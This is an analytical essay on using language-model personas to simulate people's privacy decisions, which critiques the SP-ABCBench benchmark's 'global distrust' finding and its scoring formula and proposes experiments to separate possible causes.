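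In *Measuring Privacy* (2016), Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum tested Westin's categories using vignettes, short descriptions of someone collecting or using information. They varied details such as the type of information, who received it and how the recipient used it, and participants judged whether each use was acceptable. The details strongly affected these judgments across Westin's groups, and even people classed as unconcerned objected to some uses. This supports contextual integrity, although participants were judging vignettes rather than deciding what to disclose.

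Some evidence suggests that people differ in general openness. In the experiment with 200 students, those who left an email address admitted to 29% of the sensitive behaviours, compared with 19% among those who did not. That gap is almost as large as the one between the casual and professional pages. John and colleagues note that the difference between the email groups may reflect either lasting differences between people or how they felt that day.

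A person can also have a stable rule that depends on context. Someone who tells her doctor everything and her employer nothing is consistent, even though her disclosure rate varies greatly between situations.

### The privacy paradox

The privacy paradox is that people say they are worried about privacy and then give their information away. Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt gave an early demonstration in a 2001 online shopping experiment. According to Brandimarte, Acquisti and colleagues in *Privacy concerns and information disclosure*, even the most concerned participants revealed a great deal, including information that had little to do with the product they were buying.

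This gap between concern and behaviour limits how well a persona prompt can work when it describes a person's attitudes. *Strangers on a Plane* cites studies in which privacy questionnaires predicted actual disclosure weakly at best. Flemings and Annavaram similarly found, when simulating real people, that stated privacy attitudes were often not the most useful information to give a model. A model that always refuses to disclose when its persona "worries about data collection" would be more consistent than real people with that worry.

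Daniel Solove, a legal scholar, argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that the paradox does not exist. A survey question about privacy in general measures a broad attitude, whereas a purchase or a sign-up is a decision about one risk in one setting. Someone can value privacy highly and still think it is safe to give a pizza shop a phone number. On this view, the decision is weak evidence of how much the person values privacy overall.

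Statistical evidence also makes the gap between privacy concern and behaviour look smaller. *Online Privacy Concerns and Privacy Management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined the results of 166 studies and found that people with greater concern shared somewhat less information and took more protective measures, although the relationships were small. Concern therefore has some influence on behaviour, but researchers cannot predict from concern alone what a person will do on a particular page.

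The dispute is partly about which behaviour counts as inconsistent. Solove's argument works well when people have judged a specific risk to be low, but less well for the students in *Misplaced Confidences*, who disclosed less when the risk of exposure fell. Their response to the setting is hard to explain as sensible, but they did respond to it. For simulation, this matters more than whether the response was rational, because a faithful model has to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their good judgments.

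### Fatigue and resignation

Some people disclose information because they have stopped trying to protect it. This can result from privacy fatigue, the weariness and cynicism that come from facing too many privacy decisions. Choi, Park and Jung (2018), in *The Role of Privacy Fatigue in Online Privacy Behavior*, surveyed internet users and found that fatigue was more strongly related to their privacy behaviour than privacy concern was. Someone with privacy fatigue may click "accept" without noticing the cues a designer has put on the page.

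Resigned people care about control over their information but believe they have already lost it. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) surveyed about 1,500 American adults and found that 58% both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and accepted that they had little. This challenges the idea that people who disclose have decided the benefits are worth it, because many may see no point in refusing.

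Like a global distrust policy, fatigue and resignation could make people insensitive to cues, but they would disclose information instead of withholding it. A resigned man might distrust every company and still give all of them his real name. A language model prompted only with his distrust of companies could easily simulate him withholding it, which would be wrong even though the description of his attitude was correct.

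### The mixture in a faithful simulated population

A faithful simulated population would include people who make the same decision whatever the cue and people whose decision depends on it. Experiments that show each person only one version of a page cannot determine the size of each group. For example, in the case of the Viernheim letters, let A be the share of voters who would agree to take part with or without the promise, N the share who would refuse either way, D the share who would agree only without the promise, and E the share who would agree only with it.

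The two groups of voters give two equations:

A + D = 41.9%

A + E = 22.2%

If the promise attracted nobody, E is zero, A is 22.2%, D is 19.7% and N is 58.1%, and 80.3% of people would make the same decision with or without the promise. If instead everyone who agreed after reading the promise would have refused without it, A is zero, E is 22.2%, D is 41.9% and N is 35.9%, and only 35.9% would make the same decision either way. Both populations, and every mixture between them, fit the observed rates exactly, even before allowing for sampling error, so a simulation could match both rates with the wrong mixture of people.

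*What is privacy worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2010) found that the values people placed on their privacy did not follow a bell curve. This hints that the population may contain distinct types of people, although a single type can also produce such a distribution. The valuations also changed with the order of the choices and with what people already had, so a person's price for privacy is not a fixed trait.

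To measure the mixture, researchers would need to observe the same people in several situations with different cues. They would also need to randomize the order of situations for each person, because earlier questions change how intrusive later ones seem. The resulting proportions would apply only to the population and kinds of disclosure studied. Someone who never reveals a medical condition, for example, may freely give out an email address.

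## The benchmark tests in which global distrust appeared

Li and colleagues describe blanket distrust in two of the eleven behaviour tests in SP-ABCBench: the sign-up page and the survey with a casual or professional design. They use the phrase "global distrust policy" for the survey, but the sign-up page is a better example of one.

### What the benchmark contains

SP-ABCBench has 30 tests, which Li and colleagues built from 15 published studies of people. Four attitude tests compare simulated answers to privacy and security questionnaires with human answers. Fifteen coherence tests check relationships among the answers, such as whether simulated users who worry more about privacy also see more risk in disclosing information. Eleven behaviour tests vary a situational cue and compare what simulated users do in each version of the situation. Only these tests can show whether a simulated user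 ignores a cue, because the others don't vary one.

Li and colleagues chose studies that reported a measurable effect, could be reproduced with text or pictures, and had been widely cited or replicated. They took the behaviour tests from a 2015 review of privacy research by Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein.

| Situation | What varies | Action counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up page | Link to a privacy policy | Giving real details |
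| Sensitive survey | Casual or professional design | Answering honestly |
| Question about shoplifting (two tests) | Whether a banner puts earlier admissions at 75%, puts them at 25%, or is absent | Admitting it |
| Question about a shameful fantasy | Whether respondents can later choose which answers the report includes | Answering honestly |
| Survey invitation | Elaborate promise of confidentiality | Agreeing to take part |
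| Mobile coupon service | Mention of a privacy law | Signing up |
| Gift card | Starting with an anonymous $10 card or a traceable $12 one | Choosing the anonymous card |
| Social-media profile | Notice that an acquaintance has viewed it | Restricting it to friends |
| News site | Personalised or generic ads | Opening the ad settings |
| Buying batteries | Privacy ratings beside the listings | Paying more for privacy |

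Simulated users who distrusted everything would behave the same way in every version of a test. They would never take the counted action in the first seven tests, where it means disclosing something or taking part, and would always take it in the gift-card, profile and advertising tests, where it is the cautious choice.

The sign-up, survey and battery tests use screenshots. The other tests describe the situation in words, which can change what the test measures. In the German experiment behind the invitation test, the promise of confidentiality probably deterred people by making them suspect that the questions would be sensitive. The benchmark's prompt describes the invitation as "suggesting a neutral, non threatening survey topic" in both versions, which may keep the promise from raising that suspicion.

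Li and colleagues tested twelve models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, counting GPT-5 twice because they ran it with two amounts of reasoning. All of the models date from 2025, so the scores do not describe the models of late 2026. Each model ran with all four persona types, and each pairing of model and persona type produced 11 behaviour scores, for a total of 528.

### The sign-up page

With privacy-primed personas, at least 99 of every 100 simulated users gave false or partial details on each version of the sign-up page. With scenario-primed personas, all 100 did so without the link, but only 21 did with it. The cue effect, meaning the link's effect on the share of users giving real details, was therefore between −1 and +1 percentage points for privacy-primed users and 79 points for scenario-primed users.

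The scenario-primed users' rationales mentioned the link as a reason to trust the site. Li and colleagues say that the privacy-primed users instead "applied a blanket distrust heuristic", but do not say which model produced these answers. If the same model produced both sets, as the comparison implies, it could detect the link in the screenshot, so a failure to detect it does not explain why the privacy-primed users did not respond to it.

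Disclosure is very low and the cue does not change it, as expected on a single test under a global distrust policy. It is less certain that people would have behaved differently. Li and colleagues write that the scenario-primed result closely matches the published effect, but they print no human disclosure rates for this test. They cite Hoofnagle and Urban's article on Westin's categories, which draws on surveys of what Americans know and believe about privacy, not on an experiment with sign-up pages. People who think a privacy policy guarantees protection may well find a link to one reassuring, but we cannot infer from that belief how many more of them would give their real names. An increase of 79 points would be more than twice the largest effect in the human experiments on page design, control and confidentiality.

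A floor effect could also hide a modest response to the link. If the share of honest users rose from 0.5% to 2%, which is about as strong a response as a rise from 40% to 60% among people, a sample of 100 would still contain at most one honest user about four times in ten. The result rules out a response anything like that of the scenario-primed users, but not one of ordinary human strength from a very low starting point.

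This one test also does not show that the distrust was global, because Li and colleagues do not report whether the simulated users who lied on the sign-up page also refused the coupon service or declined the survey invitation. Nor do they give the sign-up results for demographic or biographical personas. Users with those personas may have lied on both pages too, in which case the description of privacy attitudes would not be what made the privacy-primed users distrustful.

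### How the benchmark scores a response to a cue

Most behaviour scores depend on r, the ratio of the rates of the counted action in the two versions. Li and colleagues set up the ratio so that a value above 1 matches the direction of the human effect. The score is 50r for ratios up to 1 and 50 + 50 × ln(r)/ln(100) for ratios from 1 to 100. Any higher ratio scores 100.

The attitude and coherence formulas subtract points for distance from the published human result. The behaviour formula does not include the human ratio, and it gives more points for a larger effect even when the effect is already much larger than the human one. This conflicts with the benchmark's description of several behaviour tests, in which a ratio closer to the published one indicates better alignment.

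Li and colleagues give a ratio of 1.4 as an example, but say only that it scores above 50. The table below shows the scores their formula gives for that ratio and some others.

| Rate without the cue | Rate with the cue | Cue effect (points) | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 50% | 70% | +20 | 1.4 | 53.7 |
| 5% | 7% | +2 | 1.4 | 53.7 |
| 70% | 50% | −20 | 0.71 | 35.7 |
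| 1% | 100% | +99 | 100 | 100 |

A simulation that copied people exactly would score only a few points higher than one whose users ignore the cue. The score is also the same for a rise from 50% to 70% as for a rise from 5% to 7%, which a designer would hardly notice.

In the experiments with known human rates, a perfect simulation would get only a modest score. The ratios in the three page-design comparisons ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, which correspond to scores of 51.7 to 57.4. A simulation that exactly matched the Viernheim voters' response to the promise of confidentiality would score 56.9.

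High scores require very low rates in one version. If 40% of simulated users disclose without the cue, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5 even if everyone discloses with it, and the score cannot exceed 60. Li and colleagues report scores above 95 on some behaviour tests, which take a ratio above 63. With 100 simulated users per version, that is possible only if at most one of them took the counted action in the less favourable version. Had two done so, the score could not have passed 92.5. (The battery test may be an exception, because it measures a price premium and the paper does not explain how that becomes a ratio.)

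The score is especially unstable when almost nobody discloses in either version, as would happen under a global distrust policy. Suppose one privacy-primed user gave real details on the sign-up page and the other 199 did not. If that user saw the page with the link, the ratio is 1/0, which has no upper bound. If the user saw the page without it, the ratio is 0/1 and the score is 0. If nobody gave real details, the ratio is 0/0, which has no value.

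The paper gives no rule for a zero in the denominator. Statisticians often add 0.5 to each count in such cases, but this would help only a little here. The score would be 61.9 if the single honest user were on the page with the link and 16.7 if that user were on the page without it, although the cue effect is one percentage point in either case. The ratio is also undefined for the scenario-primed users, since 79 of them gave real details with the link and none did without it. This is less worrying because any sensible treatment of the zero would give them a score at or near 100.

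For the test on control over publication, the appendix inverts the ratio. It divides disclosure under low control by disclosure under high control, but then states that a ratio above 1 matches the human finding that control increases disclosure. If disclosure in a simulation rose from 50% with low control to 75% with high control, the printed formula would give a ratio of 0.67 and a score of 33.3, instead of the correct 1.5 and 54.4. The mistake may be confined to the appendix. But if the scoring used the printed ratio, it gave higher scores to simulations that reversed the effect, and some of the models that Li and colleagues describe as reversing the effect may have reproduced it.

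In that example, inverting the ratio changes the average over the eleven behaviour tests by 1.9 points, which is as large as the lead of scenario-primed personas over demographic ones.

### The casual and professional surveys

The term "global distrust" comes from a run of the survey test, in which simulated users can answer honestly, skip the question or lie. If they behaved like the people in the human experiments, more of them would answer honestly on the casual page.

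Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scored 76.14 on this test with demographic personas and 1.05 with scenario-primed ones. Li and colleagues explain the low score by saying that the scenario-primed personas "induced a global distrust policy that suppressed consideration of interface cues".

The score of 1.05 is hard to reconcile with that explanation. It corresponds to a ratio of about 0.021, so honest answers were nearly 50 times as common on the professional page as on the casual one. If the simulated users had stopped considering the page's design, the ratio would have been near 1 and the score near 50.

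If 100 simulated users saw each page, as in the sign-up test, readers can recover the results from the scores, because only one pair of whole numbers up to 100 produces each score after rounding.

| Personas | Honest on the professional page | Honest on the casual page | Cue effect of the casual page (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 9 of 100 | 100 of 100 | +91 | 76.14 |
| Scenario-primed | 95 of 100 | 2 of 100 | −93 | 1.05 |

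On this reconstruction, 95% of the supposedly distrustful users confessed to everything on the professional page. They distrusted the casual page and disclosed less there, which is a reversed cue effect. Even without the assumption about sample size, a ratio of 0.021 rules out a fixed policy unless almost nobody disclosed on either page. The rationales suggest that more users did disclose, since Li and colleagues say these users trusted the professional survey.

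The simulated users had some reason to distrust the casual quiz. One rationale objected that "I don't know who's asking these questions", and the people who rated the designs for John and colleagues also considered the casual page much less secure. The students who answered the survey still confessed more on that page, whereas the simulated users confessed less. "Global distrust" may have been meant to describe a general suspicion that led the model to judge each page by its trustworthiness and overlook how harmless a silly quiz can feel. But the simulated users confided on the university page and lied on the page with the cartoon devil, so their decisions still depended on the situation.

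The high-scoring run is also flawed, because it exaggerates people's response to the casual design. The simulated users with demographic personas reasoned that a silly quiz had no real consequences, but they lied on the professional survey to protect their personal information. Li and colleagues consider this a match for the mechanism in the human study, and the effect is in the right direction. However, the reconstructed effect is 91 points, while the casual design raised people's admissions by only 4 to 11 points, or perhaps 27 points among students who had something to admit. A simulation that copied the first group of students exactly, at 17% and 28%, would have scored about 55, some 20 points below this run.

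A designer who used either run to estimate how much a casual page changes disclosure would be badly wrong. Both runs used the same model, yet the effect of the page almost exactly reversed, which shows how much the result can depend on the persona prompt. Li and colleagues do not print the biographies from the low-scoring run, so it is unclear which words caused the reversal or whether the biographies explicitly mentioned suspicion of online quizzes.

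### What the average scores show

With demographic personas, the twelve models' average scores across all 30 tests ranged from 50.36 (GPT-4.1) to 63.63 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-4.1-Mini scored about ten points higher than the larger GPT-4.1, and giving GPT-5 more reasoning lowered its score from 60.02 to 59.07.

These averages are a poor measure of sensitivity to cues, because only 11 of the 30 tests vary a cue and a score of 50 means something different in each kind of test. In an attitude test, it means the average simulated answer was one standard deviation from the human one. In a coherence test based on correlations, it means the correlations were off by 0.25 on average. In a behaviour test, it usually means the cue had no effect.

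The behaviour scores alone are more informative, with a mean of 56.14 and a median of 51.51 across all models and persona types. A score of 51.51 corresponds to a ratio of 1.15, such as a rise in disclosure from 40% to 46%. In about half of the results, the cue had an effect no larger than that or worked in the wrong direction. This suggests that weak responses were common, but it doesn't show that they were too weak, since the page-design comparison with the largest human sample had a similar ratio of 1.17.

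For the same reason, the model with the best behaviour score may not have simulated people best. Gemini 3.0 Flash averaged 67.07, nearly eight points ahead of the next model. If its ratio were the same on every test, that average would imply a ratio of 4.8, well above the ratios in the page-design and confidentiality experiments. Some of Gemini's lead could come from exaggerating effects that other models reproduced at about the right size.

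The averages are only weak evidence that privacy-primed personas cause a general loss of sensitivity. In the four models that Li and colleagues used to test different prompts, privacy-primed and demographic personas had the same average behaviour score, 56.45. Across all twelve models, demographic personas averaged 56.65 and scenario-primed personas 58.55. The paper does not report the other two averages, one of which is for privacy-primed personas, but the overall mean and the reported range imply that they were about 54.0 and 55.4. Privacy-primed personas therefore scored between one and three points lower than demographic ones.

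Equal averages are compatible with privacy priming doing no harm, but also with gains on some tests offsetting harm on others. The gap between the persona types might be clearer if describing a person's privacy attitudes usually made the model refuse everything. But the score is poorly suited to detecting that gap, because a simulation that ignores a cue can score within a few points of one that responds as people do. Both persona types could also have been insensitive to the cues on many of the same tests.

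Scenario-primed personas had the highest average behaviour score and responded strongly to the policy link, but the worst of the survey runs described above also used them. Over all 30 tests, switching from demographic to scenario-primed personas raised GPT-4.1's score by 7.4 points but lowered GPT-4.1-Mini's by 6.6.

Privacy-primed personas did best on the attitude tests, averaging 71.87 compared with 54.46 for scenario-primed ones. Their answers could also be quite realistic. When Li and colleagues asked about shredding documents, 125 of 759 privacy-primed users mentioned practical obstacles such as not having a shredder, while only one scenario-primed user mentioned lacking the equipment. A researcher who chose a persona type by its questionnaire results would therefore have picked the type that ignored the policy link.

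### How common global distrust was

Li and colleagues do not estimate how often simulated users followed a global distrust policy. They present the sign-up page and the survey as illustrations, and the frequency cannot be worked out from the 528 behaviour scores. A score near 50 could come from blanket distrust, blanket trust, a mixture of the two, or an accurate simulation of a small human effect. Where disclosure was close to zero, blanket distrust could score anywhere from 0 to 100.

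The way they selected rationales to read makes an estimate even harder. They sampled at random from runs that scored at least 80 and runs that scored below 50. Two researchers read the samples and agreed on terms that marked different kinds of reasoning. They then counted those terms across all the simulated users in particular runs. A fixed policy with the same disclosure rate in both versions scores exactly 50, so it belongs to neither group. Chance differences would put some of these runs just below 50, but reversals, which are a different failure, would still be overrepresented in the low-scoring group.

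Li and colleagues warn against treating the rationales as definitive causal explanations, and one of their comparisons supports this. With theory-informed prompting, simulated users wrote much more about costs and benefits but made broadly similar decisions about admitting to shoplifting. A rationale that cites a blanket rule may therefore be better evidence of how the model presents its decision than of whether it would decide differently on another page.

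Li and colleagues also ran no significance tests on the scores, reasoning that a low temperature makes the answers vary little from run to run and that more simulated users could make almost any difference significant. That is a fair objection to using significance as a measure of importance, but a ratio with a tiny denominator is still uncertain. The low temperature also did not apply to the GPT-5 models, which do not let users set it. Li and colleagues did check that the rankings of the models barely changed when they varied the constants in the attitude and coherence formulas. They report no such check for the behaviour formula, where the cap of 100 affects every score above 50. With a cap of 10, for example, the survey run that scored 76.14 would have scored 100.

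Li and colleagues have committed to releasing the individual answers, which would settle much of this. For each model and persona type, a researcher could count how many simulated users disclosed in each version of the seven tests where disclosing or taking part is the counted action. Low and unchanging rates across most of the seven would be much stronger evidence of a global policy than the sign-up page alone. This would work best for demographic, biographical and privacy-primed personas, whose descriptions do not depend on the behaviour test. Scenario-primed users get a new biography for each kind of scenario, so even consistent refusal across tests would not show that one description had produced it.

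## Why a persona can override the situation

On the sign-up page in SP-ABCBench, privacy-primed users gave false details whether or not they saw the policy link, while scenario-primed users responded to it. The cause could be the wording of the biography, the model that wrote it, the training of the model that plays the person, the instruction to act as a character, or the scenario. Each would need a different fix, and more than one could contribute.

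### An attitude stated without its conditions

A biography may describe a woman as guarding her privacy without mentioning any exceptions. A human reader assumes there are some, such as giving her bank her real name. A language model may instead treat the description as an instruction and apply it to every request for information.

The prompts in SP-ABCBench make it easy for a persona to override the situation. To get a privacy-primed biography, Li and colleagues added one sentence to the writing prompt, asking for the person's "security and privacy attitudes, behaviors, and decisions". The biography also has to cover job, family and hobbies in at most 150 words, which leaves little room for exceptions. In one rationale, the model went straight from the attitude, "I also guard my privacy", to the decision, "the privacy-preserving move is to skip".

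In the published example of a scenario-primed biography, Marcus accepts app permissions quickly "when the app seems useful". That condition makes the page relevant to the model's decision. It could explain why scenario-primed users responded to the link, but so could a biography that gave away the answer.

The closest evidence from privacy research comes from Takahashi and Park's simulation of a payment-app survey. In one run, they gave ChatGPT-4o each person's age group and whether the person used payment apps. In another, they also assigned a Westin category, such as privacy fundamentalist, and described it.

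| | People | No category stated | Category stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| App users who saw high risk and low benefit | 10.0% | 0% | 28.5% |
| Standard deviation of risk scores | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.87 |

When the prompt left out the attitude category, every simulated app user rated the app's benefits highly. With the category included, more than a quarter of them considered the app they used risky and not very useful. The stated attitude had weakened the influence of another fact in the prompt, that the person used the app. This result supports the explanation only by analogy, because app use is a fact about the person, not the situation, and the outcome was an opinion rather than a decision.

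A single label can also change answers substantially. In their simulation of clinical-trial advertisements, Harry and Feng tested prompts that gave the model a temporary identity. By chance, 479 simulated people answered both as a "medical skeptic" and under another identity. As skeptics, they rated their willingness to recommend the trial 2.44 points lower on a five-point scale. The relationship between trust and responses was less simple in the original survey of 829 Black Americans, where people with very low or very high trust tended to respond less favourably to an advertisement about blood pressure than people in the middle.

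If the persona's wording is the cause, one unconditional sentence should be enough to make simulated users ignore the link, and adding an exception should make them respond to it again. The explanation would fail if the exception changed nothing, or if simulated users with only four demographic facts also ignored the link. Adding instructions to weigh trade-offs raised behaviour scores by 5.2 points for biographical personas, whose writing prompt never mentioned privacy, and by 4.4 for privacy-primed ones, which fits the explanation poorly. But these scores are a poor measure of sensitivity to cues, so the result is only weak evidence against it.

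### A biography that exaggerates

The problem may start earlier, when a model writes the biography. Li and colleagues told the model that it was "a creative writer" and should make the reader feel they were meeting a real person. Someone with no particular views on privacy suits that task poorly, so the model may invent people who care about privacy more than the population does.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measured a similar tendency, which they call caricature. A simulation is a caricature if it exaggerates what distinguishes a persona at the expense of a meaningful response to the topic. They had GPT-4 write 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic, and first checked whether a classifier could tell a persona's texts from those of an unspecified "person". They then measured exaggeration:

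exaggeration = [s(persona, topic) − s(person, topic)] / [s(persona, no topic) − s(person, topic)]

The score s measures how much closer a text is to the persona's typical vocabulary than to the topic's. A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as an unspecified person would. A score of 1 means the text resembles what the persona writes when the prompt gives no topic.

When the prompt imitated an interview, the classifier identified each of the 15 personas more than 95% of the time. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. On computers and electronics, for example, simulated nonbinary people wrote about identity while the unspecified person wrote about the topic. Broad topics produced more caricature than specific ones, and exaggeration fell as Cheng and colleagues narrowed the topic of health in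 steps.

A model given a privacy-minded persona might similarly focus on privacy and neglect the page. This would be likely on a sign-up page with few details. But the study compared vocabulary, not decisions, and its personas were demographic groups, so it does not show that models caricature privacy attitudes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, looked at the writing of personas itself. They generated about a million personas with six open models and compared four levels of model-written content:

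- census facts alone, with nothing from a model
- added facts, such as occupation, that the model chose from fixed lists
- added open-ended attributes, such as political views and leisure preferences
- a free-form biography.

They then simulated the 2024 US presidential election. With Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, personas made only of census facts came closest to the real result. The simulated electorate moved left as the model wrote more of each persona, until the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, even though those results were presumably in the training data. The researchers also gave each model's personas to the other models and found the same kind of bias, so the bias did not depend on a model playing characters it had written itself.

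This is good evidence that model-written detail can skew a simulated population, but not that it makes the simulated people suspicious. As the biographies grew more detailed, they became more positive, using words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and seldom mentioned hardship. People described this way might well trust a website. A writing prompt that asks about security and privacy could still make them more suspicious, because much of what people write on those subjects urges caution.

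SP-ABCBench's questionnaire results are evidence against the idea that the personas exaggerate privacy attitudes. Privacy-primed users had an average attitude score of 71.87, which puts their answers about 0.56 standard deviations from people's. The figure for biographical personas was 0.58. Asking the writer for privacy attitudes therefore did not move the answers further from the human ones. It probably would have if the biographies had exaggerated those attitudes. The answers were fairly realistic, but the simulated users gave false details on every sign-up page, which suggests that the error arises when the model turns an attitude into a decision. The evidence is not conclusive, because these averages cover twelve models and ignore the direction of the errors.

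If exaggeration in the biographies causes the distrust, biographies written by one model should make other models withhold information too, while personas based on real people's survey answers should not. If personas with accurate attitudes ignored the link just as often, exaggeration would not be needed to explain the result. Researchers could also check for exaggeration without running a simulation, by having people count how many biographies describe someone unusually vigilant.

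### Cautious defaults from training

Developers train chat models to give safe and sensible advice, and the sensible advice about an unfamiliar website is to reveal as little as possible. A model asked to predict what Marcus would do may therefore describe what it would advise him to do.

Researchers noticed early that models could be too accurate to imitate people well. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models simulate the participants of four classic experiments. Recent models reproduced the findings of three: the Ultimatum Game, in which one player can reject another's division of money; a study of sentences that mislead the reader at first; and Milgram's experiment on obedience. The fourth tested the wisdom of crowds, in which individual estimates vary widely but their average is often good. Some models, including ChatGPT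 and GPT-4, gave estimates that were too accurate for human participants, which the paper called a "hyper-accuracy distortion".

Li and colleagues suggest that this distortion may explain why small models often outscored large ones in their benchmark. The smaller OpenAI models averaged 60.3 across all tests, and the larger ones averaged 56.5. But Aher and colleagues studied the distortion in estimates that had correct answers, and a sign-up page has no correct answer. The distortion would produce false details only if the model treated withholding information as correct, and Aher and colleagues did not test anything like that.

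Takahashi and Park provide more direct evidence of a cautious default. When they ran the simulation without stating a privacy attitude, 39.6% of the simulated respondents were classed as privacy fundamentalists, compared with 29.4% of people. Only 4 of 10,000 were classed as unconcerned, while about 9% of people were. The share of fundamentalists was also high when the researchers changed the simulated respondents' country from the Netherlands to the United States.

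Despite this caution, the simulated respondents still differed from one another. Among them, 57% of non-users of payment apps saw more risk than the median, compared with only 11% of users. In the human survey, the figures were 59% and 33%, so ChatGPT, if anything, overstated the difference between the two groups.

Cheng and Wang found that the models they tested often expressed more concern about privacy than people did, yet shared more in realistic scenarios. The models' choices also changed with the context. A model can therefore express concern about privacy by default without withholding information by default.

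The survey test in SP-ABCBench supports the same conclusion. Assuming 100 simulated users per page, the scores imply that all of them answered honestly on the casual page when Gemini 2.5 Flash was given only demographic facts. A strong general habit of caution would have prevented that. Default behavior may still differ between models, and a different model may have produced the sign-up result.

A model that is cautious by default should give false details on both pages even without a persona. This default should also vary between models and change when a developer releases a new version, even if the prompt stays the same. If a model without a persona clearly responds to the link, a cautious default can't be the only cause for that model and page.

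### Pressure to stay in character

A model may also ignore the situation to portray its character convincingly. The character's main trait could then determine its decisions even when the biography states exceptions, so this problem differs from unconditional wording. This effect should be as strong for trusting characters as for distrustful ones.

Some simulation builders reward this kind of consistency. Harry and Feng describe MatrAIx, a collection of 8.3 billion persona records whose developers report that simulated people acted as their profiles describe 91.5% of the time. By that standard, a persona described as guarding her privacy would get a perfect score for lying on every page. Harry and Feng also cite a study by Xiao and colleagues in which the models most faithful to individual personas produced the most polarised populations.

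Prompt wording can add to the pressure to follow the persona. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) uses a prompt from earlier research that instructs the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". The SP-ABCBench prompt is milder and asks for an authentic response. Each simulated user answers only once, so the model has only the biography to stay consistent with, and no earlier answers.

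Human behavior varies more with the situation than a fixed persona's does. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) describes Whole Trait Theory, in which a trait is a distribution of momentary states with a stable average. An extravert may be sociable among friends and assertive in a negotiation. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* calls language models "state-blind" because they responded to a person's stable traits but gave similar responses whatever the person's current state. Harry and Feng's fixed personas were also far too consistent, even when the prompt mentioned the setting.

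Harry and Feng also prove that fixed personas have a built-in limit, but the proof does not explain global distrust. It concerns Δ, the part of a person's reaction to a setting that differs from the reaction of similar people. If neither the persona nor the choice of setting carries extra information about Δ, the simulated reactions R cannot correlate with it. Small leaks of information allow only a small covariance:

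|Cov(R, Δ)| ≤ 4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2)

M bounds the size of the reactions, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the amounts of information that the persona and the setting leak. A fixed persona can still reproduce a reaction that similar people share. If a policy link reassures most cautious people, a simulation could show that effect without contradicting the proof, but it cannot identify which cautious people would be exceptions.

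Other studies suggest that the situation can still affect how a model with a persona behaves. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same personality description gave different impressions of personality when the assigned role and style of speech changed. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) distinguishes a model's "global" persona neurons from those that depend on the situation, and adjusts the model's behaviour using neurons associated with similar past situations. A privacy persona might rely mainly on the global neurons, which would give this explanation a basis in the model's internal workings, but the study did not test that.

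How far a persona overrides the situation may depend on the strength of its trait. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) simulated students with different ADHD profiles and found that personas of moderate intensity were the least stable. Models may therefore maintain an extreme trait more consistently than a mild one, although a trait can be stable over time without making the model ignore a cue. *The Personality Illusion* also reports that models' descriptions of their own traits do not match their behaviour well, so it is risky to assume that a persona controls both.

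If pressure to stay in character is responsible, a strongly trusting persona should give real details on both pages, and a stricter instruction to stay in character should shrink the cue effect. The explanation would lose most of its support if simulated users responded normally once the biography stated an exception, or if a stricter instruction made no difference.

### A scenario without reward, habit or haste

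The sign-up scenario consists of little more than "You arrive at a website's signup page". It omits what the site offers and why the person came. A real visitor usually wants something from the site, may let the browser fill in the form, and may need a working email address to get into the account. Li and colleagues note that privacy is usually secondary to what users are trying to do, but in their scenario it is the only thing to decide, and the instruction to think step by step removes any haste.

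The shoplifting test shows how this could matter. When the prompt told simulated users to weigh benefits, effort, trust and risk, the number whose rationales mentioned "benefit" rose from 13 to 61 out of 100, but the number who withheld the truth also rose, from 79 to 90. One simulated user correctly wrote that the question had "no clear benefit to me personally", so weighing costs and benefits could not encourage disclosure.

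The bare scenario cannot fully explain the sign-up result, because scenario-primed users saw the same pages and most gave real details when the link was present. The scenario may lower disclosure for everyone, and a privacy-minded biography may then eliminate the disclosure that remains.

Researchers could test this by giving the same scenario to people. If people also said they would enter false details on both pages, the simulated users would be matching people's answers to the hypothetical question, and the problem would be using that question to study real sign-ups.

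Another test would add a goal to the scenario, such as opening a document that a colleague has shared. If the missing reward is the problem, disclosure should rise for every persona type and a cue effect should appear. If disclosure stays near zero despite a strong reason to sign up, that explanation is wrong. But a goal also makes the scenario more specific, and Cheng and colleagues found less caricature with specific topics. The comparison therefore also needs a version that replaces the goal with irrelevant details of the same length.

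### An experiment to separate the explanations

A persona-by-cue experiment would run several personas on the pages with and without the link. For each cause, the table shows whether simulated users should respond to the link if that cause acted alone.

| Cause | No persona | "She guards her privacy" | The same sentence with an exception | Model-written privacy biography | That biography plus a goal |
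|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional wording | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Exaggerated biography | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cautious default | No | No | No | No | No |
| Staying in character | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bare scenario | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The condition without a persona isolates the model's defaults, provided that the scenario itself is not the problem. The condition with an added goal would reveal whether it is. The hand-written exception isolates the effect of the persona's wording. It should be general, such as "but she gives her real details when she has a reason to trust whoever is asking", because an exception that mentioned privacy policies would write the expected answer into the persona.

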